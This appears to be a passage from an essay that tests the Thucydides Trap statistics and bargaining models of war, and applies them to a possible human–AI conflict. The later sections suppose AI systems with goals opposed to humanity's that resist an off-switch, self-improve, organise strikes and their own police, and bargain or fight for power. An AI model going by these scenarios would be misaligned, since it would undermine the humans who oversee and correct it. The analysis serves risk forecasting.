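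A more serious problem for Harvard is that, by Lebow's figures, dominant powers were the most likely to start a war in any given year. He adds up the years each state spent in each category. Rising powers account for 24% of those years and 29 of the 120 decisions to start a war (24%), while dominant powers account for 9% of the years and 24 of the decisions (20%). The exact shares are uncertain because elsewhere in the article he gives lower totals, 16 wars for rising powers and 21 for dominant ones. Most of the dominant powers' wars were against weak or declining states.

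Harvard's list of sixteen cases can't show whether a challenger catching up is more dangerous than a leader's long supremacy because, as Chan observes in the RSIS commentary, Allison leaves out most wars of the strong against the weak, such as the Opium Wars and the Mexican-American War.

In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) also question the direction of cause. They find that power transitions are very rare, that most have been peaceful, and that wars have produced transitions more often than transitions have produced wars. This seems to contradict Chan, who says Allison overlooked many transitions, but the difference is again one of definition. Chan counts a transition whenever one major power outgrows another, while Lebow and Valentino are interested in which state leads the whole system. Chan agrees that most transitions passed without war.

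Several of the rising powers on Harvard's list rose by fighting. According to the Belfer Center, the Ottomans doubled their territory and tax base by conquering the Mamluk Empire, a few years before they attacked Hungary. Sweden built its position on the Baltic through wars with Denmark, Russia and Poland before it invaded Germany. States like these already had large armies and a habit of conquest when they met the ruling power, so a high rate of war among them may be due as much to how they rose as to the fact that they were rising. Prussia fits Allison's argument better, because its population and industry had been catching up with France's for decades before 1870.

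AI systems have been gaining on humans through research and investment rather than conquest. If much of the danger in past transitions came from states that had grown by conquest, the historical rate is too high to apply to a power that grows by other means.

### The rivalries that historians remember

Selection bias is a separate problem from the coding disputes, because it concerns cases that scholars have not noticed. When a rivalry ends in a great war, historians write books about its origins and search the preceding decades for the growth of one side and the fear of the other. A rivalry that fades leaves them much less to explain. Someone who later searches the histories for rising powers that threatened ruling ones will therefore find nearly all the rivalries that ended in great wars and perhaps only some of those that faded.

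A little algebra shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a share $r$ of all transitions end in war, that historians record every one of these, and that they record only a share $b$ of the peaceful transitions. The rate of war in their books is then

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,b}.$$

If half of all transitions end in war, and historians record every war but only one in three of the peaceful transitions, the record will overstate the rate of war. Of 24 transitions, 12 would end in war and 12 in peace, but only four of the peaceful ones would be recorded. Allison's file would then show war in 12 of 16 cases, or 75%, just as it does now.

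Nobody knows $b$, but there is some evidence that it is below one. MacDougall points to a list of 14 further candidates on the Belfer Center website, seven of which ended in war. That is a war rate of 50%, compared with 75% for the cases Allison's team found first. Selection by fame would produce this difference, but the difference doesn't prove it, because the later search extends to regional contests and lesser powers, which might be more peaceful for other reasons.

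The Belfer Center argues that selection bias does not arise when researchers have the entire universe of cases. This is correct as a statement about method, but it doesn't help here, because which cases count depends on the phrase "threatened to displace", and people apply that phrase knowing what happened next. If Japan and the United States had settled their quarrel over oil in 1941, few historians would now say that Japan, with an eleventh of America's output, had nearly displaced the United States, so the case is on the list because of the war. A team can collect every case that meets its definition and still have a biased set if wars make cases more likely to meet the definition.

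Chan makes a similar complaint about the word "revisionist", which power transition theorists use for a rising state that wants to change the international order. In his view, imperial Germany and Japan behaved much as Britain, France and the United States had when they were expanding. He suspects that scholars call a state revisionist largely because it later fought on the other side. If so, the theory that dissatisfied challengers go to war is partly true only because of how scholars label the challengers. To predict conflict from whether AI systems are satisfied with their position, forecasters would need a way to measure satisfaction in advance, and theorists have not yet agreed on one for states.

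Allison conceded that sixteen cases are too few for a statistical law and added that he never meant to make a data set for statisticians. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, finds this unsatisfactory, since Allison draws a probability from the cases anyway. The objection seems fair, because drawing a probability requires a representative list of cases, which Allison wouldn't need if he used the histories only to show how fear can lead to war.

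### Wars with and without a transition

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of transitions would lack a comparison group, and great powers used to fight often. Lebow reports that they were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% of the time in the eighteenth, and 29% of the time between 1815 and 1914. These percentages describe the great powers as a group, and any particular pair fought much less often. But Harvard's researchers followed some early rivalries for a century or more, and two neighbouring empires in the 1500s would probably have fought at some point in that time whether or not one was gaining on the other.

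If the Harvard count reflected only the general level of violence, its rate of war should have fallen when that level fell. Seven of the sixteen rivalries came to a head before 1815, and six of them led to war. Five more came to a head between 1815 and 1914, counting the First World War, and four of them led to war. The rate fell only from 86% to 80%, while great powers went from fighting in most years to fighting in fewer than a third. Allison could reasonably take this as a sign that transitions are dangerous even in peaceful times. A critic would say that in a peaceful century historians noticed mainly the rivalries that led to war. The numbers fit both readings, and twelve cases are too few to be strong evidence for either.

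Forecasters who distrust the count of transitions can start from the overall frequency of war. *How likely is World War III?* (Clare 2022) discusses a model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller in which the risk of a major war is the same every year. If the yearly risk is $p$, the chance of $n$ years without such a war is $(1-p)^n$. Clare reports that this model gives only a 21% chance of a peace as long as the present one. Counting from 1945 to 2022, that corresponds to a risk of about 2% a year, or about 33% over twenty years.

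Clare treats the 21% as a hint that the risk has fallen, and thinks there are good reasons for a fall. Nuclear weapons have made war between great powers more destructive, and trade has made peace more profitable. The New York University team reaches a similar view from the transitions themselves, since neither its list nor Harvard's includes a war between a rising and a ruling power after 1945.

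The same approach can be used to estimate the risk of human extinction from war. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) describes using Braumoeller's estimates of how war death tolls are distributed to calculate the chance that any one war would grow large enough to kill everyone, then combining this with the number of wars expected by 2100. Clare's earlier rough estimate of the chance of an extinction-level war this century was just under 1%.

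This method doesn't require anyone to decide who is rising, which is a great advantage. But it estimates the chance of a major war among all the great powers, so the chance for one particular pair must be lower, and it can't show whether a shift of power makes that pair more likely to fight. It also can't be applied to humans and AI systems, because they have no past wars with each other from which to calculate a frequency.

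All sixteen cases are supposed to be power transitions, so the presence of a transition can't explain why twelve ended in war and four did not. Wan (2026), in *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?*, sorted them by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, against three of the six without. Wan argues that allies drag each other into fights, as they did in Greece, where Athens and Sparta each led a league of cities. But states also look for allies when they expect a war, as the French king did after the Hapsburg emperor had captured and humiliated him, so the prospect of war may have led to some of the alliances. Still, the sixteen cases support alliances as a cause of war about as well as they support Allison's explanation, power transitions.

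The full comparison needs counts of wars and peaceful outcomes, each with and without a transition. Allison's team counted only pairs in a transition. Lebow counted only wars, and acknowledges that his data include no "non-wars". His count of zero therefore can't show that transitions carry no risk, because he didn't count the transitions. Houweling and Siccama counted all four.

Chan argues that a power transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. China and the United States fought in Korea long before anyone spoke of China overtaking America, and many transitions have been peaceful. Levy agrees in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, and says Organski and Kugler were wrong to treat a transition as a necessary condition for great-power war. But he adds that a factor can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still greatly raise the probability of war. Houweling and Siccama's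 data on pairs of major powers fit both points. Of the 33 pairs that fought, 21 did so without an overtaking, and 14 of the 26 overtakings were peaceful, but war was still twice as frequent among pairs with an overtaking.

Chan's examples show that power transitions don't always lead to war, but Allison doesn't think they do. The examples don't refute the weaker claim that shifts of power make war more likely. A forecaster who accepts the criticisms of Harvard's file can still believe that claim, and has a better reason for believing it than the file's count of 12 wars in 16 cases.

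Power transition scholars would add that Allison's case file is not their work. In the same roundtable, Tadeusz Kugler, a political scientist at Roger Williams University, complains that Allison's book can look like a popular rewriting of *The War Ledger*, with nearly the same countries as examples but without the citations or the care over definitions and measurement. Kugler says early researchers in this tradition claimed that war is most likely during a transition, not that transitions cause war. He also objects that Chan's book links the two bodies of work. According to the roundtable's introduction, he is concerned that the link could lend legitimacy to Allison's version and take it away from the decades of earlier research.

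This defence partly succeeds. Researchers in the tradition do have a rule that parity begins when the challenger reaches 80% of the leader's power, and Organski and Kugler did compare pairs of states with and without an overtaking. Five of the ten overtakings in their results did not lead to war, so Chan is too harsh in accusing them of picking four wars and then looking for transitions near them, without asking how often transitions passed peacefully.

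Chan also criticizes power transition theorists for leaving out the United States' replacement of Britain as the leading power, and this criticism is harder to answer. The change happened without a war between the two countries, and Chan considers it the only change at the very top since 1815. The theorists exclude it because they say the United States was not yet a contender in the central system of great powers, even as late as 1938. Yet American forces had helped decide the First World War twenty years earlier. Leaving this case out removes the clearest peaceful example, and critics object to the same kind of choice in Harvard's file.

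The tradition also has gaps that its own members admit. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends it in the roundtable, grants that researchers have not settled how to measure dissatisfaction. Levy notes that they also disagree about when war is most likely. Organski first argued that the challenger attacks before it catches up, but later argued with Kugler that it attacks after overtaking. Leading members of the school reported in a 2000 book that the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Their work therefore doesn't settle whether conflict with AI systems would be more likely while humans are still stronger or after the AI systems have overtaken them.

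## What sixteen cases can show

Even if Harvard's Belfer Center chose and coded all sixteen cases correctly, sixteen is a small sample, and quite different underlying rates of war could have produced the twelve wars it counted. If each transition had a 50% chance of ending in war, 12 or more wars in 16 would occur about 4% of the time. If the chance were 90%, 12 or fewer would occur about 7% of the time.

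A confidence interval collects the underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a version that works well with small samples. For $n$ cases with an observed share of wars $\hat p$, the 95% Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the typical distance between the true rate and the share that a researcher happens to observe. About 95% of the time, the observed share falls within 1.96 of these distances. For a true rate of 50.5% and 16 cases, the square root is 0.125, and 1.96 times that is 0.245, which is exactly the gap between 50.5% and 75%. So 50.5% is the lowest rate that fits. Solving for both ends gives

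$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

and for 12 wars in 16 cases the interval runs from about 51% to 90%.

Organski and Kugler counted 5 wars in 10 overtakings, which gives an interval of about 24% to 76%. Houweling and Siccama counted 12 in 26 among all major powers, which gives 29% to 65%. A true rate of 60% would fit all three counts, so the gap between Harvard's 75% and the other teams' figures near 50% could be chance. The teams also defined their cases differently, which could also explain some of the gap.

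More cases would narrow the interval, but slowly. A margin of ten percentage points either side of 75% would require about 72 transitions. The Belfer Center found sixteen in five centuries, and at that rate 56 more would take another 1,750 years.

### Starting from a prior

The Wilson interval uses only the sixteen cases. Most people also have some opinion about how often rivals fight, and Bayesian statistics gives a way to combine the two. The forecaster first spreads belief over all possible rates of war, from 0 to 1. This starting distribution is the prior. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, which gives each rate $p$ a weight proportional to

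$$p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ act like imaginary cases that the forecaster has already seen, $a$ of them wars and $b$ of them peaceful. If $s$ of $n$ real cases then end in war, the forecaster multiplies the prior by the probability of that result, which is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$. The exponents add up, so the answer is another Beta distribution, with $a+s$ wars and $b+n-s$ peaceful cases. Its mean is

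$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n},$$

and this is also the probability of war in the next case of the same kind.

A forecaster with no opinion might use $a=b=1$, which treats every rate as equally likely, or the Jeffreys prior, $a=b=\tfrac12$, a standard choice that has even less influence on the result. Someone else might expect war in about a quarter of transitions, because Houweling and Siccama found war in 23% of the pairs of major powers in which neither overtook the other. That person could give this expectation the weight of 8 cases or, if more confident, 20.

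| Prior | After 12 wars in 16 | After 5 wars in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys ($a=b=\tfrac12$) | 74% | 50% |
| All rates equally likely ($a=b=1$) | 72% | 50% |
| About 25%, held loosely ($a=2$, $b=6$) | 58% | 39% |
| About 25%, held firmly ($a=5$, $b=15$) | 47% | 33% |

Sixteen cases are enough to move a sceptic a long way, from 25% to 47% even in the firm version. They are too few to bring the sceptic and the open-minded forecaster together, who still differ by about 25 percentage points. (The 23% is a slightly unfair starting point, since it is a rate for stretches of about twenty years, and Harvard's researchers followed some rivalries for much longer.)

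### Could chance explain the difference?

Organski and Kugler's comparison group allows a test that the Harvard file does not. They found 5 wars in 10 cases with an overtaking and none in 10 without. Suppose that overtaking had nothing to do with war, so that the five wars landed at random among the twenty cases. The first war would land in the overtaking group with probability 10/20. If it did, nine of the nineteen remaining places would be in that group, so the second would land there with probability 9/19, and so on:

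$$\frac{10}{20}\times\frac{9}{19}\times\frac{8}{18}\times\frac{7}{17}\times\frac{6}{16} \approx 0.016.$$

The opposite result, with all five wars among the cases without an overtaking, would be just as surprising, so researchers usually count both. This procedure, called Fisher's exact test, gives a probability of 0.03. If overtaking made no difference, a split this lopsided would appear about once in thirty tries.

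That figure is below the customary 0.05 threshold for significance, but Organski and Kugler warned that chance might have produced their result. The test treats the five entries as separate events, though they come from at most four wars. If they came from only three, a fairer comparison would be 3 of 8 against 0 of 10, which raises the figure to about 0.07. The test also assumes that the period, the list of leading powers and the measure of power were fixed in advance. A slightly different choice of any of them could move a war from one row to another, which matters a lot with only five entries.

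The same test on Houweling and Siccama's larger data gives about 0.07 for the three or four strongest powers and 0.025 for all major powers. So the evidence that overtaking is associated with war is moderately good, and better than the evidence for any particular rate.

### Recoding the cases

Chan warned in the RSIS commentary that adding or removing a few cases could alter the evidence significantly. His own suggestions can be used to test how much. They include seven times when China or Japan peacefully overtook another power, and several wars missing from the sixteen cases, such as the one between Prussia and Austria in 1866.

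| Version of the record | Wars | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard file | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| Add the 1866 war | 13 of 17 | 76% | 53–90% |
| Add the seven peaceful overtakings | 12 of 23 | 52% | 33–71% |
| Add the 1866 war and the seven overtakings | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Add 1866, remove Germany in the 1990s | 13 of 16 | 81% | 57–93% |
| New York University list, no exclusions | 14 of 21 | 67% | 45–83% |

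The last row adds back three dynastic or religious cases that the New York University team set aside. The team's case list, *I. Spain v. Portugal*, includes all three. Two of them were wars, so excluding the three did not change the team's rate of exactly two thirds.

Whether the lower rates are legitimate depends on the Belfer Center's own criteria, especially the requirement that the ruling power lead in some region or domain. The Austro-Prussian War of 1866 seems to qualify, but the Center mentions Prussia's victory only as background to the Franco-Prussian War.

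Of the seven peaceful cases, China's overtaking of Japan fits best. China replaced Japan as the largest economy in East Asia, and if "political influence in Europe" can be a domain, as it is for Germany in the 1990s, economic leadership in East Asia presumably can too. The other cases are weaker. Russia was already in decline after the Soviet collapse, and it is unclear what China displaced it from. Harvard lists the Soviet Union as a rising power until the 1980s, so a coder who also counted it as a ruling power that Japan overtook would need to name a separate domain. Britain and France only fell below Japan and China in the world GDP ranking.

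A coder who added only 1866 and the case of China and Japan would get 13 wars in 18, or 72%. Chan's additions therefore lower the rate to about 50% only under a loose reading of the criteria. A strict reading would probably also remove Germany in the 1990s, which would raise the rate. The rate differs by nearly thirty percentage points between the strict and loose readings, about as much as the uncertainty from having so few cases. Finding more transitions would reduce the uncertainty from the small sample, but not the difference that comes from how the criteria are read.

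### Relevant cases or many cases

A forecaster may accept every case in the file and still doubt that we can learn much about the present from wars between sixteenth-century dynasties. The New York University team considers the period since 1945 the most relevant to China and the United States. Hanania also prefers to focus on recent decades and finds their record more encouraging.

Harvard's researchers list nine cases since 1816, and six of them ended in war (67%). Since 1945 they list two, the Cold War and the reunified Germany, and neither did. The observed rate of war is then 0%, which nobody should take literally after two observations. With the Jeffreys prior the estimate is

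$$\frac{0.5 + 0}{1 + 2} \approx 17\%.$$

If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate of war is 25%. The 95% range under the Jeffreys prior runs from almost zero to about 67%, which includes most of the rates anyone has proposed. Because the class is so small, the estimate also depends heavily on how cases are coded. All seven of Chan's peaceful overtakings happened after 1945, and adding them makes the record no wars in 9 cases and lowers the Jeffreys estimate to 5%.

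Moving to a smaller class makes the cases more like the one at hand but leaves more to chance. The trade can be put in numbers. Suppose a forecaster uses the observed rate from $n$ cases whose true rate $p$ differs by $d$ from the rate that applies today. On average, the squared error of the estimate is

$$d^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The first term is the error from using the wrong class, and the second is the error from having few cases. With Harvard's sixteen cases and a true rate of 75%, the second term is about 0.012. With two recent cases and a true rate of 20%, it is 0.08. The two recent cases are the better guide if $d^2$ is more than the difference, 0.068, so $d$ must be above 26 percentage points. In this example $d$ is 55 points, so a forecaster would do better with the two recent cases. If today's true rate were 50%, $d$ would be only 25 points, and the sixteen old cases would be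 the better guide despite their bias.

But $d$ depends on today's rate, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out. The last two of the sixteen cases were both peaceful, which would happen one time in twenty if the four peaceful cases were placed at random. This is limited evidence that something changed, and nuclear weapons are a plausible reason. The evidence would be stronger if someone had proposed 1945 as the dividing line before knowing the outcomes.

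Date is also only one way to decide which cases are relevant. Wan thinks that most of Harvard's cases fall well short of the US-China rivalry in scale and stakes, and that only the two world wars and the Cold War are comparable. Those are four entries in the Harvard file, three of which ended in war, so the estimate with the Jeffreys prior is 70%. Narrowing the file by date instead gives 17%, although both methods are sensible and both sets include the Cold War.

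### Fewer than sixteen separate cases

All the formulas so far treat the cases as independent, but the Belfer Center's cases are connected. Britain and France each appear in eight of the sixteen, and ten involve at least one of them. In two consecutive entries, Britain rises against France and then France rises against Britain. Germany appears in four entries, and the Belfer Center's account of the Second World War begins with the peace terms that ended the First.

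Harvard's researchers also had to decide what counts as one case, and did not do so consistently. The Second World War fills two entries, one for Germany and one for Japan. The First World War fills only one, although the Belfer Center attributes it to two rivalries, between Germany and Britain and between Germany and Russia. Merging the two Second World War entries gives 11 wars in 15 cases. The Anglo-French entry before 1789 contains four wars, and the entry for Japan's rise contains two. Counting each of those wars separately instead gives 16 wars in 20 cases. The rate stays between 73% and 80%, but the number of cases, and therefore the apparent precision, depends on how the researchers divided them.

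The problem is worse in a count of pairs, such as Houweling and Siccama's. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes how general wars grow as linked issues draw in the great powers one by one, as territorial disputes did before the First World War. A war with three major powers on each side counts as nine pairs at war, but these are not nine independent observations. If the first two powers had settled their quarrel, most of the nine pairs might have stayed at peace.

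Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size. If cases come in clusters of $m$, and the outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ cases carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for power transitions. As an illustration, clusters of four with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce sixteen cases to about eight. Six wars in eight cases is still 75%, but the interval widens to 41–93%, and a rate below one half is no longer hard to reconcile with the data.

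Some of the links between cases are negative, which the formula doesn't cover. The Belfer Center attributes Germany's peaceful rise since the 1990s partly to its leaders' knowledge of how the earlier rivalries had ended. If countries learn from wars, one war makes the next less likely, and no single rate of war applies to the whole period.

Pooling the Harvard and New York lists would not make the forecast more reliably precise. Together they have 26 wars in 37 cases, for which the formula gives an interval of 54–83%. But the New York team adopted Harvard's method and literature, so pooling them would count most of the wars twice.

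### A second explanation for the same wars

Wan's comparison of cases with and without alliances shows how easily a small set of cases can seem to support a theory. War followed in 9 of the 10 cases with alliances (90%) and 3 of the 6 without (50%). This difference depends on only four peaceful cases, three of which had no alliances. If alliances made no difference, at least three of the four would fall in that group about 12% of the time by chance (one-sided Fisher's exact test).

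So the pattern could easily be chance, and with only four peaceful cases to explain, others like it would be easy to find. If a researcher tried ten unrelated features, such as a shared border or religion, that each divided the sixteen cases ten to six and had no effect on war, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one looked as impressive as alliances do.

Wan may still be right about alliances, but we can't tell from Harvard's file whether the shift of power or the alliances caused the wars. Hanania lists omitted variables among the main faults of Allison's work. To separate two causes, a researcher would need cases with each cause alone, with both, and with neither. Every case in the file involves a shift of power, and even if some didn't, dividing sixteen cases into four groups would leave about four in each.

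A forecaster who thinks shifts in power caused the wars would apply the high rate of war in these cases to any rival that grows quickly, including AI. One who thinks alliances caused them would first ask whether AI systems and humans will have allies who can drag them into a fight. The sixteen cases provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

### The same population

If Harvard's researchers found every transition since 1500, 75% is an exact description of the past and needs no confidence interval. The figure becomes uncertain when someone uses it to forecast, because they are then assuming that the process that produced the sixteen cases will also produce the seventeenth.

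Wan makes a related point using the philosopher Jenann Ismael's distinction between general and single-case probabilities. A general probability is a conditional probability for a class of events, such as the rate at which war follows a power transition, while a single-case probability is for one particular event. Wan concludes that inferring the second from the first requires considerable caution, even for China and the United States.

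Every interval in this section assumes that step is valid. The Wilson formula uses only the number of cases and the number that ended in war, so it gives the same range, 51% to 90%, for 12 wars in 16 transitions as for 12 heads in 16 coin tosses. It therefore can't show whether the next case is of a different kind. The Beta prior has the same limitation, because its imaginary cases are supposed to come from the same process as the real ones.

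A statistician can sometimes test this assumption by comparing old cases with new ones, as with the cases before and after 1945, but there are no cases between humans and AI systems to compare. Even if researchers found 1,600 transitions between states, 1,200 of which had ended in war, the interval would shrink to 73–77%, but a forecaster would still need another reason to think the rate applies to AI.

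## The case for reasoning from the causes of war

A forecaster could justify applying the historical rate of war to AI by showing that the causes of war between states will also be present between humans and AI systems. But a forecaster who can show this can reason from those causes directly and no longer needs the rate. Researchers who study the causes of war can also use the differences between AI systems and states to inform their forecasts, while someone who starts from the war counts can mainly treat those differences as reasons for doubt.

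### Why rivals usually settle

Most of this work builds on a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Two sides, A and B, want to divide something valuable, such as territory, with a total value of 1. A gets $x$ and B gets $1-x$. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a fraction $d$ of the value.

In Goldstein's example, A has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the stakes. A expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, and so does B. A therefore prefers any share above 0.4 to war. B prefers peace as long as it keeps at least 0.4 itself, which leaves up to 0.6 for A. Any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. In general, that range is

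$$p(1-d) \le x \le 1-(1-p)(1-d),$$

and its width is always exactly $d$. By settling, the two sides get to share what the war would have destroyed.

This result assumes that neither side likes fighting for its own sake, that a war always has a winner, and that the two sides can split the stakes at any point. It also assumes that both know $p$ and $d$, and that both value a share in proportion to its size. Finally, it assumes that each side acts as a single decision-maker and that keeping the peace uses no resources.

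Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, draws out what this means for dissatisfied powers. At most one side can prefer war to the existing division, so the other side always has something to offer. Suppose humans hold 90% of the world's resources and AI systems 10%, with even odds in a war that would destroy 20%. The AI systems would rather fight, since they expect 40% from war. But humans also expect only 40%, so they would do better to give up another 30% of the resources than to fight. Organski and Kugler expected dissatisfied challengers to start wars, whereas in this model they get better terms. (The terms can be very costly for humans, so a low chance of war does not mean a low chance of losing control.)

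Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at $a$ and B puts its own at $b$, no division satisfies both when

$$(a+b)(1-d) > 1.$$

If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, $a+b$ has to exceed 1.25, so two evenly matched sides would each have to overrate their chances by more than about 12 percentage points. Slantchev adds that peace can also use up resources, because both sides may have to stay armed to protect the deal. If guarding the peace would use up more than a war would, there may be no deal worth making.

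### When one side is growing stronger

Rivals can also fail to settle even when they agree about everything. Suppose they divide the stakes twice, now and later. The rising side's chance of winning a war is $p_1$ now and a higher $p_2$ later. A war now decides both rounds, and the winner takes everything in each, less the share $d$ that the war destroys. The declining side gives the later round a weight of $\delta$ relative to the present one.

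By fighting now, the declining side expects $(1-p_1)(1-d)$ in each round. If it waits, the most the rising side can offer it today is everything, which is worth 1. Later it can count only on what it could win by fighting then, $(1-p_2)(1-d)$, because a stronger rival has no reason to leave it more. The declining side therefore fights if

$$(1-p_1)(1-d)(1+\delta) > 1+\delta(1-p_2)(1-d).$$

If $\delta=1$, $d=0.1$ and $p_1=0.2$, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 to the declining side. If its rival's chance of winning will rise to 0.5, waiting is worth up to 1.45, so peace is just possible. If that chance will rise to 0.9, waiting is worth at most 1.09, so the declining side attacks. It attacks whenever its rival's chance will rise above about 0.51.

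Both sides would prefer to war a deal in which the declining side took everything now and half of the stakes later. The declining side would get 1.5 and the rising side 0.5, compared with the 0.36 the rising side expects from war. But when the later round came, the declining side could get only 0.09 by fighting, and the rising side could break its promise without penalty. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot convince the other that it will keep the deal. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) quote Fearon's conclusion that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears being attacked.

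*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) derives a similar condition with a one-off cost of war in place of $d$. If the declining side cares equally about both rounds, it fights when the rising side's chance of winning will more than double. A chance of one half or higher cannot more than double, so in both versions the danger is greatest while the rising side is still fairly weak. This fits Organski's early view that war comes before the overtaking, though here the declining side starts it.

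That timing depends on $\delta$, the weight given to the later round. If "later" covers decades and "now" covers a year, $\delta$ can be far above 1.

| Weight on the later round, $\delta$ | The declining side fights if $p_2$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.23 |

*With $d=0.1$ and $p_1=0.2$.*

When the future counts for nine times as much as the present, a rise in one side's power from 0.2 to 0.24 is enough to cause war. The rising side cannot hand over enough in a short first round to make up for the other side's long period of weakness afterwards. A fast and lasting shift is therefore far more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

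Bas and Coe study what happens when nobody knows whether the shift will come, as when a rival is trying to build a new weapon. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting, and when states expect to fight later anyway. In the example with $\delta=1$, the prospect of a jump from 0.2 to 0.9 leads to war only if the declining side thinks the jump has more than about a 44% chance of happening. They argue that the United States held back before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 partly because its leaders, who knew about the Soviet programme, expected it to take much longer. To predict a preventive war over AI, a forecaster would need to know what leaders expect from AI, which may differ from what AI later does.

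### Goldstein's application to AI

Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason about what an opponent will do, and have power comparable to humanity's. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because scores on tests of AI do not translate into a chance of victory and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Weapons that kill people, such as nerve gas, also may not harm machines.

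Goldstein grants that if both sides find it equally hard to predict who would win, they might be uncertain without disagreeing. But he thinks AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and that many people will regard AI as docile and assume humans cannot lose. If humans put their chance of winning at 100%, and war would destroy 20% of the stakes, no deal is possible once AI systems put their own chance above 25%. His point about overconfidence seems stronger than his point about different reasoning, because today's language models learn from human writing and may share many human habits of judgement.

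He also expects a large and fast power shift because AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may come to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in AI coding agents' work for AI developers. Goldstein considers sudden jumps the most dangerous, citing Fearon's later argument that rational rivals may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually.

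Humans and AI systems might bargain over some things that would themselves shift power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans become weaker if they let AI systems improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat.

A war between humans and AI systems might also have few limits. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that wars between states often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping points, which he called focal points, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These work best when each side has something similar to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities.

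Goldstein describes this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let $q$ be the chance that the opponent chooses limited war. Limited war has an expected value of $0.4q$ and total war has an expected value of $0.3q+0.1(1-q)$, so limited war is the better choice only if $q$ is above one half. Two sides with no shared history may not trust each other that much.

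Goldstein lists the lack of focal points among the causes of war, but in the bargaining model it could also make war less likely. If both sides expect any war to become total, $d$ is higher, and both prefer a wider range of deals to fighting. The lack of focal points is better evidence that a human–AI war would be terrible than that one would happen.

Goldstein bases his remedies on these causes. Better measurement of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games would help the two sides agree on the odds. Limits on capability growth, and on AI systems improving other AI systems, would slow the power shift. To create focal points, governments could give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. They could also publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. Goldstein also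 suggests giving AI systems property rights, so that they gain from trade with humans, and a place in democratic institutions.

Some of these measures work against each other. Territory and property would give AI systems more to lose, but also more power. Goldstein suggests varying the designs of AI systems to make it harder for them to act together, but systems that can't act together would also find it harder to keep a peace agreement.

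Slantchev's analysis helps show why Goldstein leaves out AI systems that could defeat humans with almost no losses. A side that is certain to lose still has some leverage, since its opponent would rather make a small concession than suffer the losses of a war. With $p=1$, A expects $1-d$ from fighting, so B could hold out for a share of up to $d$. If AI systems could defeat humanity with losses equal to 0.1% of the stakes, humans could hold out for at most 0.1%, so peace would still be possible in the model but would leave humans with almost nothing.

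### Who bargains, and who controls the shift

The model has two players, but neither humanity nor AI is obviously a single player. Goldstein answers that AI systems could organise gradually. They might begin by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money in digital currencies, and eventually run their own police forces. They could also fight without a government, as rebels do in civil wars.

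This shows that a war is conceivable without a united AI side, but a bargain requires more coordination, because someone has to agree on behalf of the AI systems and then make them comply. If they could coordinate well enough to do serious damage but not to keep a promise, the case for expecting a settlement would be weak. The case would also fail if an AI system pursued its goal without considering offers at all.

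The model also assumes that neither side controls the power shift. But humans design AI systems, train them and supply their electricity, which gives them more control over AI's growth than any declining state has had over its rival's. In the two-round example, humanity could avoid the commitment problem by slowing AI development so that $p_2$ stayed at 0.5.

Whether humanity could stop AI development in practice depends on how well people act together. Bas and Coe argue that it is reasonable to treat a shift in power as outside the players' control when the new technology is worth more than it costs and nobody can enforce an agreement to do without it. Both conditions may hold for competing governments and companies, even though humanity as a whole could stop. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually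 let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so controlling chips may only delay the shift.

Fearon's model leaves out the main reason humans build AI, which is that it could make the stakes larger. Suppose AI systems would produce so much in peacetime that the later stakes would be multiplied by $g$, and a war now would prevent this growth if humans won. In the example with $p_2=0.9$, waiting is worth up to $1+0.09g$ to humans, which beats fighting once $g$ reaches about 5. Humans might therefore rationally accept even a very large power shift if they expected a small share of a much richer world. However, they would be guaranteed only as much as they could win by fighting.

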